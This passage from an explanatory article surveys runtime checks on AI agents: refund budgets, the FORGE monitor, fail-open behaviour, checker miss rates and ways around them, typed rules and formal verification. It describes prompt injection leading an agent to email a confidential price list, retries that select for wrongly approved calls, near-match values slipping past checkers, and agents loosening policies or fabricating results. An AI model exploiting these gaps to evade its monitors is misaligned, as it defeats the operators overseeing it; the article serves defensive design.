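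In symbols, let *a* be the amount of the new refund, *S* the money that the shop has refunded today, and *R* the money that the decision point has reserved for permits without a reported outcome. It may allow the refund only if

*a* ≤ 100 and *S* + *R* + *a* ≤ 500.

The request supplies *a*, but *S* and *R* must come from stored records that the agent can't write to.

Storing the total isn't enough if requests arrive together. If the total is 380 euros after four refunds and two more requests arrive at the same moment, two parts of the program can both read 380, calculate 475 and issue a permit, which brings the total to 570. Saha therefore requires an atomic reservation, in which checking the budget and setting the money aside happen in one indivisible step. The second request then fails because 475 euros are already taken.

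A refund may also draw on several budgets, such as 500 euros a day for the shop and 200 for each customer. Saha requires the decision point to check every budget before it reserves anything. Otherwise a customer who had reached the personal limit could keep making requests, and each would take 95 euros from the shop's budget before failing.

Large shops may run several copies of the decision point. If two copies each keep their own 500-euro budget, each can allow five refunds and the fraudster gets the full 950 euros. Saha permits copies only if they behave like a single store for budgets, approvals and the emergency stop. *ZeroGate* points out that periodically copying a database from one machine to another doesn't achieve this. *Token Budgets* (2026), a preprint that catalogues 63 incidents of agents exceeding their budgets, proposes a central service that keeps the balance and lends out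 parts of it. It leaves the implementation, and the problem of connections that fail halfway through, to future work.

Tools, sessions and agents must also share one budget. If each has its own total, a fraudster can get another 500 euros by starting a new conversation. Saha shares budgets across tools with different names. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a preprint on limiting the computing resources of agents, likewise sets allowances that retries, restarts and new identities can't renew. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), the ledger keeps one record for each combination of action and user confirmation, so asking again from another session returns the old record and no new budget.

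When one agent delegates work to another, *Concordat* (2026) subtracts the helper's allowance from the parent's so they can't spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by delegating a negative one. The developers fixed this in the next version. The shop's program needs the same check on refund amounts, because a refund of minus 95 euros would increase the amount left in the daily budget.

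A daily budget limits losses from fraud but doesn't detect it. The same person can take 475 euros today and 475 tomorrow, and a shop with many honest complaints may use up its 500 euros by midday. A smaller budget per customer helps with both problems, as long as customers can't easily open new accounts.

### Harmful sequences without amounts

Some combinations of permitted steps cause harm that a budget would not catch, because there is no running total to limit. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a supplier's document, read an internal price list, and send email. If the supplier's document contains an injected instruction, the agent could email the price list to the supplier.

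The preprint *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime monitor called FORGE that takes the history into account. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and links each event to the later events it may have influenced. Its policies are rules in Datalog, a logic language whose basic rules always produce an answer on a finite set of facts. For the price list, the rule would deny any external email that depends on both an untrusted document and confidential data.

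When the agent is about to act, FORGE does the following:

1. It suspends the action and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the graph contains everything on which that message depends.
3. It collects facts about the action, the verified identity of the user or agent, and the history.
4. It applies the rules. One rule that denies the action is enough to block it. Otherwise a rule that allows it lets it through, and if no rule applies, the operator's default decides.

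Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it, but only under two assumptions. The first is complete mediation, which means that FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect. The second is "faithful observation", which means that the facts given to the rules correctly describe the events, identities and dependencies. An extra link in the graph can only cause unnecessary denials, but a missing link can hide the confidential file that an email draws on.

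FORGE covers two common web-request libraries and the tool calls of several agent frameworks. It misses code that opens a network connection another way. Its graph may also be incomplete if one intercepted function starts several tasks at once. Palumbo and colleagues state both limits, and they exclude policies that permit something unsafe or let the agent modify the monitor.

Their tests compared agents with and without FORGE:

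| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks of a top-secret file in five attacks | 5 | 0 |
| Unauthorised database queries in 15 drug-safety trials | 40 | 0 |
| Successful attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| Airline customer-service tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer-service tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

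AgentDojo plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. Its scoring counts some attacks as successful even if FORGE blocked the resulting calls. Excluding those attacks lowers the attack success rate from 0.9 to 0.2 percent. The remaining successes concern the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this setup, so its guarantee doesn't cover them. In both AgentDojo conditions, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

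The drawback is in the fourth row, where the agent completed 21 percentage points fewer legitimate tasks. In customer service, FORGE improved the average results because it explained why it had blocked an action, which let the agent correct its mistake. The effect varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0 to 77.5 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent.

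The monitor itself took a median of less than a millisecond per decision on the airline tasks. On AgentDojo, the median run took about 6 percent longer, but the mean rose from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds, so a minority of runs must have slowed considerably. Blocked agents often need more calls to the language model before they find a permitted way to finish.

FORGE wouldn't replace the shop's daily budget. Its policy language has no built-in notion of time, so enforcing a daily limit would require a separate record of when each refund happened.

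### When the checker is slow or unreachable

If the decision point crashes, loses its connection or takes too long, the enforcement point has no verdict. Saha requires operators to choose explicitly what it does then:

| Behaviour | Rule for the enforcement point | Result in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Perform no action that needs a permit | All refunds stop |
| Cached list | Perform only low-risk actions from a stored list, and save the log entries for later | Staff can look up orders, but refunds stop |
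| Fail open | Perform the action anyway | Refunds continue with no limit |

Saha restricts the cached list to actions that only read data or that the system can reverse, and excludes everything that needs a budget, an approval or a special condition. A 40-euro refund is harmless by itself, but it is excluded because it draws on the daily budget, and the enforcement point can't check the current total while the decision point is unreachable. The list can also go out of date. If a manager activates the emergency stop during the outage, a disconnected enforcement point won't receive the update.

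Failing open is defensible for the forum, which can check posts after an outage as long as it keeps a list of those that went through unchecked.

The operator must choose how long the enforcement point waits for a slow checker. Schrock treats a timeout like a lost connection and requires the enforcement point to withhold the action. If the language model that reads complaints usually answers in four seconds and the enforcement point gives up after three, most actions that need its verdict will be blocked. The enforcement point must also withhold the action if the verdict is unknown, a field is missing, or the digest doesn't match the action. The refusal must take effect before any change that relies on approval. A program that marks a refund as approved, requests the verdict and then tries to undo the entry would violate this rule, because another program could act on the entry before it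 is undone.

A checker can also fail open because of an internal fault, even when the connection to it works. In Yu's runtime, users can choose a mode that bypasses most permission questions. That mode still runs fixed safety checks, then an optional classifier. If the classifier crashes, the action proceeds. Yu documents this as a deliberate consequence of the user's choice, but an operator who knows only that "a classifier checks every command" would be misled.

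Designers disagree about how to report an internal failure. The policy engine that Joshi and colleagues built returns "default deny" for every exception, timeout or missing rule, which is simple and safe. Saha advises against reporting a broken database as a routine denial, because staff could mistake a defect for a strict policy. The shop can satisfy both by refusing the refund and using a separate reason code that alerts an engineer.

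### How refusals become an outage

The simplest way for an attacker to turn failing closed into an outage is to send more requests than the decision point can handle. Saha measured roughly 1,940 to 2,840 complete decision-and-report cycles per second on one machine, depending on how the program saved its results. Palumbo and colleagues reached about 24,000 decisions per second when they replayed recorded requests. A language model needs far more computing time per verdict, so an attacker can overload it with far fewer complaints. The shop can protect the model by having the rule engine first reject impossible claims, such as those without a valid order number.

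Human reviewers' time is even more limited. If a manager spends three minutes on each refund above 100 euros, 300 invented claims for 140 euros take 15 hours to review, and genuine customers wait behind them. Saha recommends limiting how quickly anyone can create approval requests and letting unanswered requests expire after a deadline. Both measures keep the queue short, but neither separates genuine claims from invented ones. If the whole shop shares one limit, an attacker can use up the quota, and honest requests expire along with the rest. Limits per customer account work better if accounts are hard to create.

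Unused reservations are harder to notice. An attacker who controls an agent obtains five permits for 95 euros each and never uses them. The permits reserve 475 of the day's 500 euros, so the decision point denies every refund above 25 euros. No payment has failed and no money has moved, so the payment provider's records contain nothing unusual.

The permit's deadline limits the damage, because the decision point releases the reserved money when the deadline passes. Saha also requires it to log the release. With a deadline of five minutes, the attacker has to obtain five new permits every five minutes, or 1,440 a day, to keep the budget blocked, which is easy to detect. The shop could also cap the number of open permits per agent, which would stop the attack sooner but might delay an honest agent on a busy day.

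Checking the remaining budget without reserving any of it would avoid blocked reservations, but it would bring back the race between simultaneous refunds. *Agent libOS* (2026), a preprint on an operating layer for agents, uses such a check only to reject requests that can't fit the budget, then makes a durable reservation before the action starts. It releases the reservation if the action definitely never began. If the outcome remains unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the full reserved amount.

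Saha's release at the deadline lets someone who blocks reports push spending past the cap. If the shop charged the full amount instead, the same person couldn't exceed the budget but could exhaust it with payments that never happened. The payment provider's records can settle most unclear cases.

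## Why do checkers miss violations?

Even if the shop ensures that no refund goes out without a genuine, current verdict, the checker can still return "allow" for a refund that the policy forbids. Any checker that judges free text will sometimes make this error, and the rate depends on the policy, the subject, the language and how often the sender can try.

### Errors in a million posts

Three rates describe how often a checker is wrong:

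- Recall is the share of violations that the checker flags, whether it denies or escalates them. With 95 percent recall, it misses 5 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations.

Suppose a forum receives 1,000,000 posts in a month and 1,000 of them break its rules. Its checker has 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate:

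| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted posts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The checker misses 50 violations. It also flags 10,940 posts, of which only 950 are violations, so its precision is about 8.7 percent. If a moderator spends three minutes on each flagged post, reviewing the month's queue takes 547 hours.

Precision is low because violations are rare. If 100,000 of the million posts broke the rules, the same checker would have a precision of 91 percent.

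Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when violations are rare. This checker's accuracy is 99.0 percent, but a program that allowed every post would reach 99.9 percent and miss all 1,000 violations. Many studies therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The forum's checker has an F1 of 16 percent, but it would score 97 percent on a test set in which half the items are violations. An F1 from a published test is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform on a platform where violations are much rarer. F1 also doesn't show whether a checker's errors are mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

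### Moving the threshold

A trained classifier usually returns a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which it flags an item. A lower threshold catches more violations and raises more false alarms. With invented but plausible figures, the forum's choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
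| Medium | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches 40 more violations but adds 39,960 false alarms, or 999 for each extra violation. That many false alarms may be acceptable when checking for threats of violence, but hardly when checking for posts about cheating in a video game.

If a language model returns only "allow" or "deny", the operator can set a decision threshold only by also reading the probabilities the model assigns to those words. Without them, the operator has to reword the policy or the prompt, and the effect on the rates of missed violations and false alarms is harder to predict than the effect of changing a threshold.

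### Twenty attempts

Recall describes a single attempt, but someone whose refund is refused can ask again. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of being missed, the chance of at least one miss in *n* attempts is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

This gives a 5 percent chance of getting a violation through in one attempt, 23 percent in five, 64 percent in 20 and 90 percent in 45. On the forum, if the writers of all 1,000 violations tried 20 times each, about 640 would get their post through at least once, compared with 50 if each tried once. Better recall lowers these chances, but repeated attempts still raise them. With 99 percent recall, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds 18 percent of the time, and an even chance takes 69 attempts instead of 14.

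A checker can miss violations even when no one is acting in bad faith. If the software lets an agent revise a refused call and resubmit it until the checker approves it, the loop selects for calls that the checker wrongly approves.

Repeated attempts are often not independent. A rule engine always gives the same answer to the same request, so 20 identical attempts are no better than one. Language models also tend to repeat their verdicts on identical text, as Fujiyama and Shamim's panel of judges did. In the extreme case, a checker always misses the same 5 percent of violations and always catches the rest, so the chance of a miss stays at 5 percent however often the sender tries. Real checkers fall between this case and full independence, because some violations are much harder to detect than others. If the miss rate averages 5 percent but differs between violations, the chance of at least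 one miss in 20 attempts is at most 64 percent, provided that the sender learns nothing from earlier attempts.

A sender who learns from refusals can exceed that limit. If the chance of a miss rises from 5 to 10 percent after the tenth attempt, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 79 percent.

Rate limits reduce the number of attempts in a given period, but not the chance that each one succeeds. With three attempts a day, the sender has a 14 percent chance of at least one success on the first day and a 66 percent chance within a week. The delay still helps if someone reviews the refusals in the meantime.

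A cap on total attempts works better. After three refusals, the shop could send every further request about an order to a person, which would hold the chance of an automatic miss at 14 percent. It should count refusals by order rather than by customer account, because a fraudster can open seven accounts to get 21 attempts but can't invent a paid order. The forum has nothing comparable to count by, so how well its cap works depends on how well it controls new accounts.

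### Policies that leave the answer open

Measuring recall requires knowing which cases are violations. The shop's policy allows refunds for goods that "arrived broken". If a kettle works but has a cracked lid, employees may disagree about whether it is broken, and therefore about whether a checker that allows the refund has missed a violation.

A gap in the policy causes a different problem. Suppose the policy covers refunds to cards but not store credit, and a language model allows 5,000 euros of credit. No written rule forbids this, so a test against the policy would not count it as a miss, even though the shop has lost the money.

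*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on checkers that reason before they decide, warns that incomplete or ambiguous policies can cause failures even in a checker trained to follow its policy, but it doesn't measure how often. The boundary between harmful and harmless requests can be unclear even in researchers' test sets. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the 315 requests in MultiJail, a collection meant to contain only harmful requests. The model rated 45 of them as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asked how to prevent criminals from using the writer's own credit card.

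Researchers often remove doubtful examples before testing checkers. For *ExpGuard* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues had three language models assign each specialist example to a category of harm, and discarded the 4.8 percent on which no two agreed. This makes the scoring cleaner, but it excludes the examples on which an unclear policy is most likely to cause errors, so the scores probably overstate how well checkers perform.

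### Judging by the wrong rule

Even when a policy is clear and complete, a language model may miss violations because it judges by the general idea of harmful text it learned in training instead of the supplied rule. This matters most for rules that are specific to one business. For example, a request to send a refund to a different card contains no insult or threat, and is a violation only because the shop's rule forbids it.

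In *LPG*, a preprint from Johns Hopkins University, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether checkers follow the rules they are given. They gave each model an item and a list of rules, and the model had to decide whether the item broke any of them. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, with and without a reasoning step, and DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply rules written by its users.

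Removing the whole list lowered accuracy by 12 to 20 percentage points. All three F1 scores fell below 6 percent, from 26.9 percent for plain Qwen3-4B, 55.1 percent with reasoning and 56.6 percent for DynaGuard, because the models labeled almost everything safe. What they had learned about harm in general was therefore nearly useless for finding these violations.

The researchers then removed only the rule that each item broke. The item was now permitted, so a model that followed the list should have changed its verdict to "safe". Qwen3-4B did so in 64 percent of cases and its reasoning version in 82 percent, but DynaGuard did so in only 36 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training had weakened its ability to reason about the policy.

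The errors in this test are false alarms. A checker that flags items that no rule covers may also overlook a rule when the text looks innocent, but the test doesn't measure that. A general idea of harm can't fully explain DynaGuard's result, because it flagged almost nothing when the list of rules was empty. It may have stretched one of the remaining rules to fit the item. In some cases a remaining rule may have applied, making the flag correct.

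The order of the rules should make no difference at all, but it did:

| Checker | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, other orders | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |

GuardReasoner, another checker that writes out its reasoning, became more accurate when the researchers shuffled the rules, so the original order wasn't always the best. For an operator, the share of verdicts that stay the same after shuffling matters more than the change in accuracy, because adding a gift card rule at the top of the policy could change verdicts on items that have nothing to do with gift cards.

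LPG, the checker that Li and colleagues built in response, must give the number of the violated rule with every "unsafe" verdict. It analyses the writer's intent and which rules are relevant in ten internal steps without generating text, which makes it about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with reasoning. The researchers varied the rule lists in training so that the model couldn't memorise the rules' positions.

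On the test set in the table, LPG reached 96.9 percent accuracy. A harder set averaged nearly 14 rules per item, with some lists shuffled and some violated rules removed. LPG scored 72.2 percent on that set and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8 percent, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty of up to 1.3 points across repeated runs. Both test sets resemble LPG's training data. Naming the rule makes a verdict easier to audit, but applying a long list of rules correctly remains difficult.

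### Other languages

Checkers probably miss more violations in languages that are rare in a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues provide relevant evidence, but their study measured refusals by chat models, not classification by checkers. They sent MultiJail's requests in ten languages to 16 models from five developers, varying the randomness settings to give 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses, and GPT-5.2 graded whether each response was a safe refusal.

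Earlier studies found more failures in less widely used languages. Many GPT models fit this pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0 percent of the English requests and 12.3 percent of the Bengali ones. Several configurations share a model, so this doesn't mean that a third of the models fail most often in English.

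A chat model's refusal rate doesn't measure how often a checker would miss violations. The model may recognise that a request is harmful and answer anyway, which is a failure of restraint, not detection. It may also refuse because it hasn't understood the request. The study would count that refusal as safe, but a checker that doesn't understand a post could just as easily allow it. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok for refusals of this kind and found them in only 2.2 percent of cases.

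Two other findings may carry over to checkers. Responses in the less widely used languages varied more from one attempt to the next. If checkers vary in the same way, retries would raise their miss rates more in those languages. The requests with the largest gaps between languages also included six severe mistranslations, one of which changed "hot-wire a car" to "warm a car". A platform that translates posts before checking them could miss a violation this way. Overall, though, translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variation in those gaps.

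OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the company's two open checkers on a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge translated into 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3 percent in Spanish, 72.7 percent in Swahili and 60.2 percent in Yoruba. The smaller one scored 52.6 percent in Yoruba. A model that understands exam questions poorly in a language will probably also misread posts in it, but the exam doesn't test classification, so its scores can't be converted into a miss rate.

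### Specialist subjects

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for its risk. A request for ways to hide large haircuts is a request for help misleading investors, but a checker that applies only the everyday meaning of the word may miss the violation.

Choi and colleagues, from the Korean university KAIST and the online bank KakaoBank, built a test of 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless questions about them. Other models supplied the answers. The researchers compared existing checkers with ExpGuard, their own, by F1 score:

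| Checker | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 14.1% | 2.6% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| Aegis-Guard-Defensive | 82.9% | 87.2% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

An F1 close to zero means that a checker caught almost none of the violations. The commercial services check mainly for hate, sexual material, violence and self-harm. A polite question about asset values falls outside those categories, so the services could miss it even if they interpreted the jargon correctly. A company that relies on such a service for a financial chatbot is in effect checking against the wrong policy.

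Specialist training explains part of ExpGuard's lead. When the researchers retrained it without the examples from the three fields, its F1 on questions fell from 93.3 to 85.3 percent, close to WildGuard's. Its F1 on answers fell only from 92.7 to 92.0 percent, so most of its lead there must come from something else. Choi and colleagues emphasise ExpGuard's 15.3-point lead over WildGuard on answers, but its lead over Aegis-Guard-Defensive was only 5.5 points.

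ExpGuard also had an advantage on the test because the same procedure produced both the test and its training data. Researchers with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed closely with the language models that had assigned them, but no specialist checked the medical or legal labels. Even in finance, some labels are debatable. For example, the data set labels a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, though according to its own explanation the practice isn't always illegal. All the items are in English.

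The team also measured how often checkers miss harmful requests that an attacker has disguised. For some checkers, including Llama-Guard3, the disguise lowered the miss rate on specialist requests. Choi and colleagues suspect that these checkers detected the disguise rather than the harm. An operator who tested such a checker only with disguised requests would overestimate how many undisguised ones it catches.

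### Reasoning that contradicts the verdict

A checker can apply the right rule and still return the wrong verdict. In the shop, the model might write that the policy doesn't allow the refund because it goes to a card that wasn't used for the purchase, and then enter "allow" in the verdict field. The enforcement point reads only that field, so it issues the refund.

Wang and colleagues call this under-enforcement. In the reverse case, over-enforcement, the reasoning finds nothing wrong but the verdict is "unsafe", which causes a false alarm. To measure the problem, they had a language model score each output on whether the reasoning applied the policy correctly, *S*ₚ, and whether the verdict followed from the reasoning, *S*ᵥ. The overall consistency score is a weighted average:

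*S* = λ*S*ₚ + (1 − λ)*S*ᵥ

Less consistent outputs came with lower F1 scores. Difficult items could lead to both muddled reasoning and wrong verdicts, so the correlation doesn't prove that inconsistency causes the errors.

Their checker, ConsisGuard, learns from examples in which the reasoning and the verdict agree. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the policy, an item and the correct verdict, and writes the reasoning that connects them. The researchers discard examples with low consistency scores and train a smaller model on the rest. They then adjust the parts of the model that produce the reasoning and the verdict, so that these stay related as they were in the consistent examples.

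The 7-billion-parameter ConsisGuard scored only slightly higher than the best earlier checker, GuardReasoner-8B. Its F1 averaged 81.6 percent on five tests with users' requests and 81.7 percent on five with models' responses, compared with 80.8 and 81.2 percent for GuardReasoner-8B. Removing the adjustment inside the model lowered each average by less than one point.

One of the comparisons shows that a more consistent checker can be less correct. A version trained with a standard method for learning from preferences had a higher consistency score on requests (9.65 versus 9.36 on a ten-point scale) but a lower F1 (80.7 versus 81.6 percent). A checker can misinterpret the policy and still give verdicts consistent with that misinterpretation. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the language model that assigns the scores may be biased.

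OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. A moderator should compare even a plausible explanation with the policy and the post.

### How accurate is gpt-oss-safeguard?

In October 2025, OpenAI ran three tests on its two open checkers. In an internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy. The other two tests used public data, one from a moderation set OpenAI released in 2022 and the other from ToxicChat, which contains messages people sent to a chatbot.

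| Model | Correct under all policies | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal checker) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without checker training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

A model can score 46.3 percent and still get most individual labels right, because an item counts as correct only if the model is right under every policy. If errors under different policies were independent, a model with 95 percent accuracy on each of 15 policies would get that score. With five policies, it would need about 86 percent accuracy on each. OpenAI doesn't state the number of policies or separate misses from false alarms, so the score is useful mainly for comparing models. By that measure, checker training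 helped considerably, and the larger open model came within six points of the internal one.

As in its launch announcement, OpenAI says that well-trained classifiers can still be more accurate than the models, and that the models are slow and costly to run.

The training may also have made the checkers easier to manipulate. In one test, a user's message tried to make the model produce a phrase its instructions forbade. The smaller checker resisted in 51 percent of cases, compared with 64 percent for the model it was built from. The larger checker resisted in 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for its original model. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the checkers, and says the cause needs more research. OpenAI doesn't give a miss rate for posts that contain similar attempts at manipulation.

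Later models have overtaken the smaller checker in at least one respect. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, compared it with other models on four public test sets. Each model had to decide whether an item was safe and, if not, name the category of harm:

| Model | Safe or unsafe, accuracy | Category, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 83.4% | 53.5% |
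| Qwen3-8B | 83.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8b | 84.4% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5 | 84.8% | 75.4% |
| GSPR (built on Qwen3-8B) | 86.4% | 77.9% |

Every other model in the table was better than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at separating safe from unsafe items, even Qwen3-8B, which is smaller and has no special training as a checker. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did better than Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.6-terra, a model from OpenAI's 2026 series, at naming the category, which is closer to applying a written policy. GSPR had trained on data from the same four sources, but it also led gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on four unfamiliar sets, by 93.1 to 89.0 percent on safety and by 79.9 to 71.2 percent on categories. Li, Zeng and colleagues didn't test the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

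One of the unfamiliar sets was the 2022 moderation set from OpenAI's own evaluation. OpenAI had measured an F1 of 82.9 percent for the smaller model using its internal policies. The same model scored 76.6 percent with the policy text and prompt from the GSPR study. The reasoning setting and choice of items may also have differed, but an operator who supplies a new policy shouldn't assume the published figure will hold.

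## What reduces misses, and what does it cost?

To reduce misses, an operator can replace the language model with a fixed rule, translate the policy into logic, add a second checker, let the checker reason for longer, or send more items for human review. These remedies address different causes of misses, and most add false alarms, delay or labour.

### A typed rule for a door lock

The preprint *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of guarding the front door of a smart home. One agent controls the lock. Other agents send it messages such as "unlock the front door", sometimes claiming that someone has confirmed the resident is home.

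The policy has seven conditions. The home's main agent must have issued a permission in the requester's own name, for this door and for the current version of the home's records. The evidence that the resident is there must come from a phone, a camera or a button and be less than 30 seconds old. The house must not be in vacation or lockdown mode.

The researchers prepared 60 situations that each break one condition and 60 that meet them all. They sent every forbidden request twice, once bare and once with an unverified claim of permission. Four families of open language models took part, two of them both with and without a reasoning step, which makes six set-ups. The averages were:

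| Protection | Unauthorised requests allowed | Authorised requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.1% | 0.8% |
| One-line rule to confirm that the resident is home | 90.8% | 3.6% |
| Full policy in the agent's instructions | 25.4% | 17.2% |
| Separate language-model checker | 17.8% | 8.6% |
| Typed rule | 0% | 0% |

The separate checker's miss rate varied widely around its average. Four of the six set-ups missed between 2.5 and 7.5 percent of violations, while Llama 3.3 missed 40.8 percent and Mistral Small 47.5 percent. Gemma without reasoning missed only 4.2 percent but blocked 40 percent of the legitimate requests. All the models were compressed versions running on local hardware, so larger commercial models may do better.

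Many of the misses involved values that almost match what the policy requires, such as "Phone" instead of "phone", a name with an extra space, or a reading 31 seconds old. With the full policy in their instructions, the agents accepted 69 percent of values with the wrong capitalization, 50 percent of those with an extra space or character, and 33 percent of readings one or two seconds too old. They accepted only 14 percent of clearly different values. The separate checkers showed the same pattern.

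In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlocks under the full policy, the agent had looked up the state that should have stopped it, so missing information was rarely the problem. A security check can't assume that two similar identifiers refer to the same thing, even though treating "Phone" and "phone" as the same word is sensible in conversation. In the shop, a card ending in 4471 is not the card ending in 4417, and a purchase made 31 days ago is outside a 30-day return period.

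A typed rule compares named fields with fixed values in the policy, as the shop's rule engine does. Zhan and colleagues allow seven kinds of comparison, including exact equality, membership of a list and age below a limit. Their program never trims spaces or converts text to numbers, and it denies the request if a field is missing. It runs before the message reaches the agent and doesn't read the message's free text, so a false claim of permission there has no effect. A decision takes about a millisecond, compared with 0.4 to 5.4 seconds for an agent that applies the full policy itself.

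The rule admitted none of 5,550 unauthorised requests. These requests largely repeat 60 situations in different wording, which the rule ignores, so they amount to far fewer than 5,550 independent tests. The rule's conditions also define the right answers. A broader test generated 682 violations of five policies for locks, a siren and a camera. The program again admitted none, and it allowed all 150 legitimate requests. These results show that the program applies its policy exactly. When the researchers removed the two conditions about the resident's presence, the program admitted all 24 requests that broke only those conditions.

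Exact matching causes false alarms when the data are inconsistent. The legitimate requests in the test all used the expected spelling, but a real sensor that reported "Phone" would have locked the resident out. The operator therefore has to standardise the data before checking them.

### Who writes the rule?

Language models that are poor checkers can still be good at writing typed rules. Zhan and colleagues had each of the six set-ups translate five written policies into code before any untrusted message arrived. A program then checked that each translation had the right format, kept the four permission conditions and accepted a known legitimate case. It accepted 28 of the 30 translations on the first try and the other two after the model saw an error message. Mistral Small, which had missed almost half the violations as a checker, got all five right on the first try. The written policies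 were already well structured, which made the task easier than translating an ordinary company handbook.

All six models also weakened the door policy when asked to relax it for convenience. The researchers' program therefore accepts an automatic update only if the old policy already allowed every request that the new one allows. A looser policy needs the owner's approval. The program blocked all 12 attempts to loosen the policy and accepted all 12 attempts to tighten it.

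Typed rules work only where someone can state the policy in fields. The shop can do this for the amount, the card and the date of purchase. It can also turn "arrived broken" into a field by requiring an inspection record with the value "broken". The forum has no such record for harassment, because the checker itself has to determine whether a post is harassment.

### Translating a policy into logic

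Formal checking extends exact rules to policies with several linked conditions, and Amazon Bedrock's Automated Reasoning policies use it. A language model translates the policy into logical statements. A solver, a program that determines whether such statements can all be true together, then checks whether the facts satisfy them.

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, a preprint, apply this approach to an agent's completed work:

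1. A language model splits the user's instructions into small questions of fact.
2. Ordinary code answers them from structured records where it can, and the language model answers the rest.
3. The language model writes formal rules that connect the facts.
4. A solver determines whether the facts meet every rule.

In the preprint's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most 800 dollars and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for 450 dollars that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for 300 dollars from 15 March. The rules become

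450 + 300 ≤ 800

flight booked ⇒ check-in date ≥ arrival date.

The budget rule holds, but the date rule fails because the hotel starts a day too early, so the verdict is "unsafe". That verdict is right even though the formula is wrong. The user asked for the same day, so the rule needed "=" instead of "≥", which also accepts every later day. A hotel booked from 20 March would pass, and the solver's proof would still be valid.

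Zhou and colleagues compared their system with a language model judging the same work directly, and with one that could write and run Python programs to check it. Claude Opus 4.5 was the underlying model in all three cases. Averaged over seven agents, the accuracies were:

| Test | Direct judgement | With Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Users' constraints on bookings and orders | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
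| Fabricated results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

The improvement is large for fabricated results, where the system can compare an agent's claim with the record of what the agent did. For users' constraints, the system still got a quarter of cases wrong. Zhou and colleagues trace the remaining errors mainly to the language model, which sometimes splits the instructions wrongly or extracts the wrong facts.

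"Accuracy" here means agreement with a vote of three language models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5 itself. If the three share a mistake, a checker that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The differences between methods are more informative than the absolute figures, though a method could also score higher by making errors similar to those of the three models.

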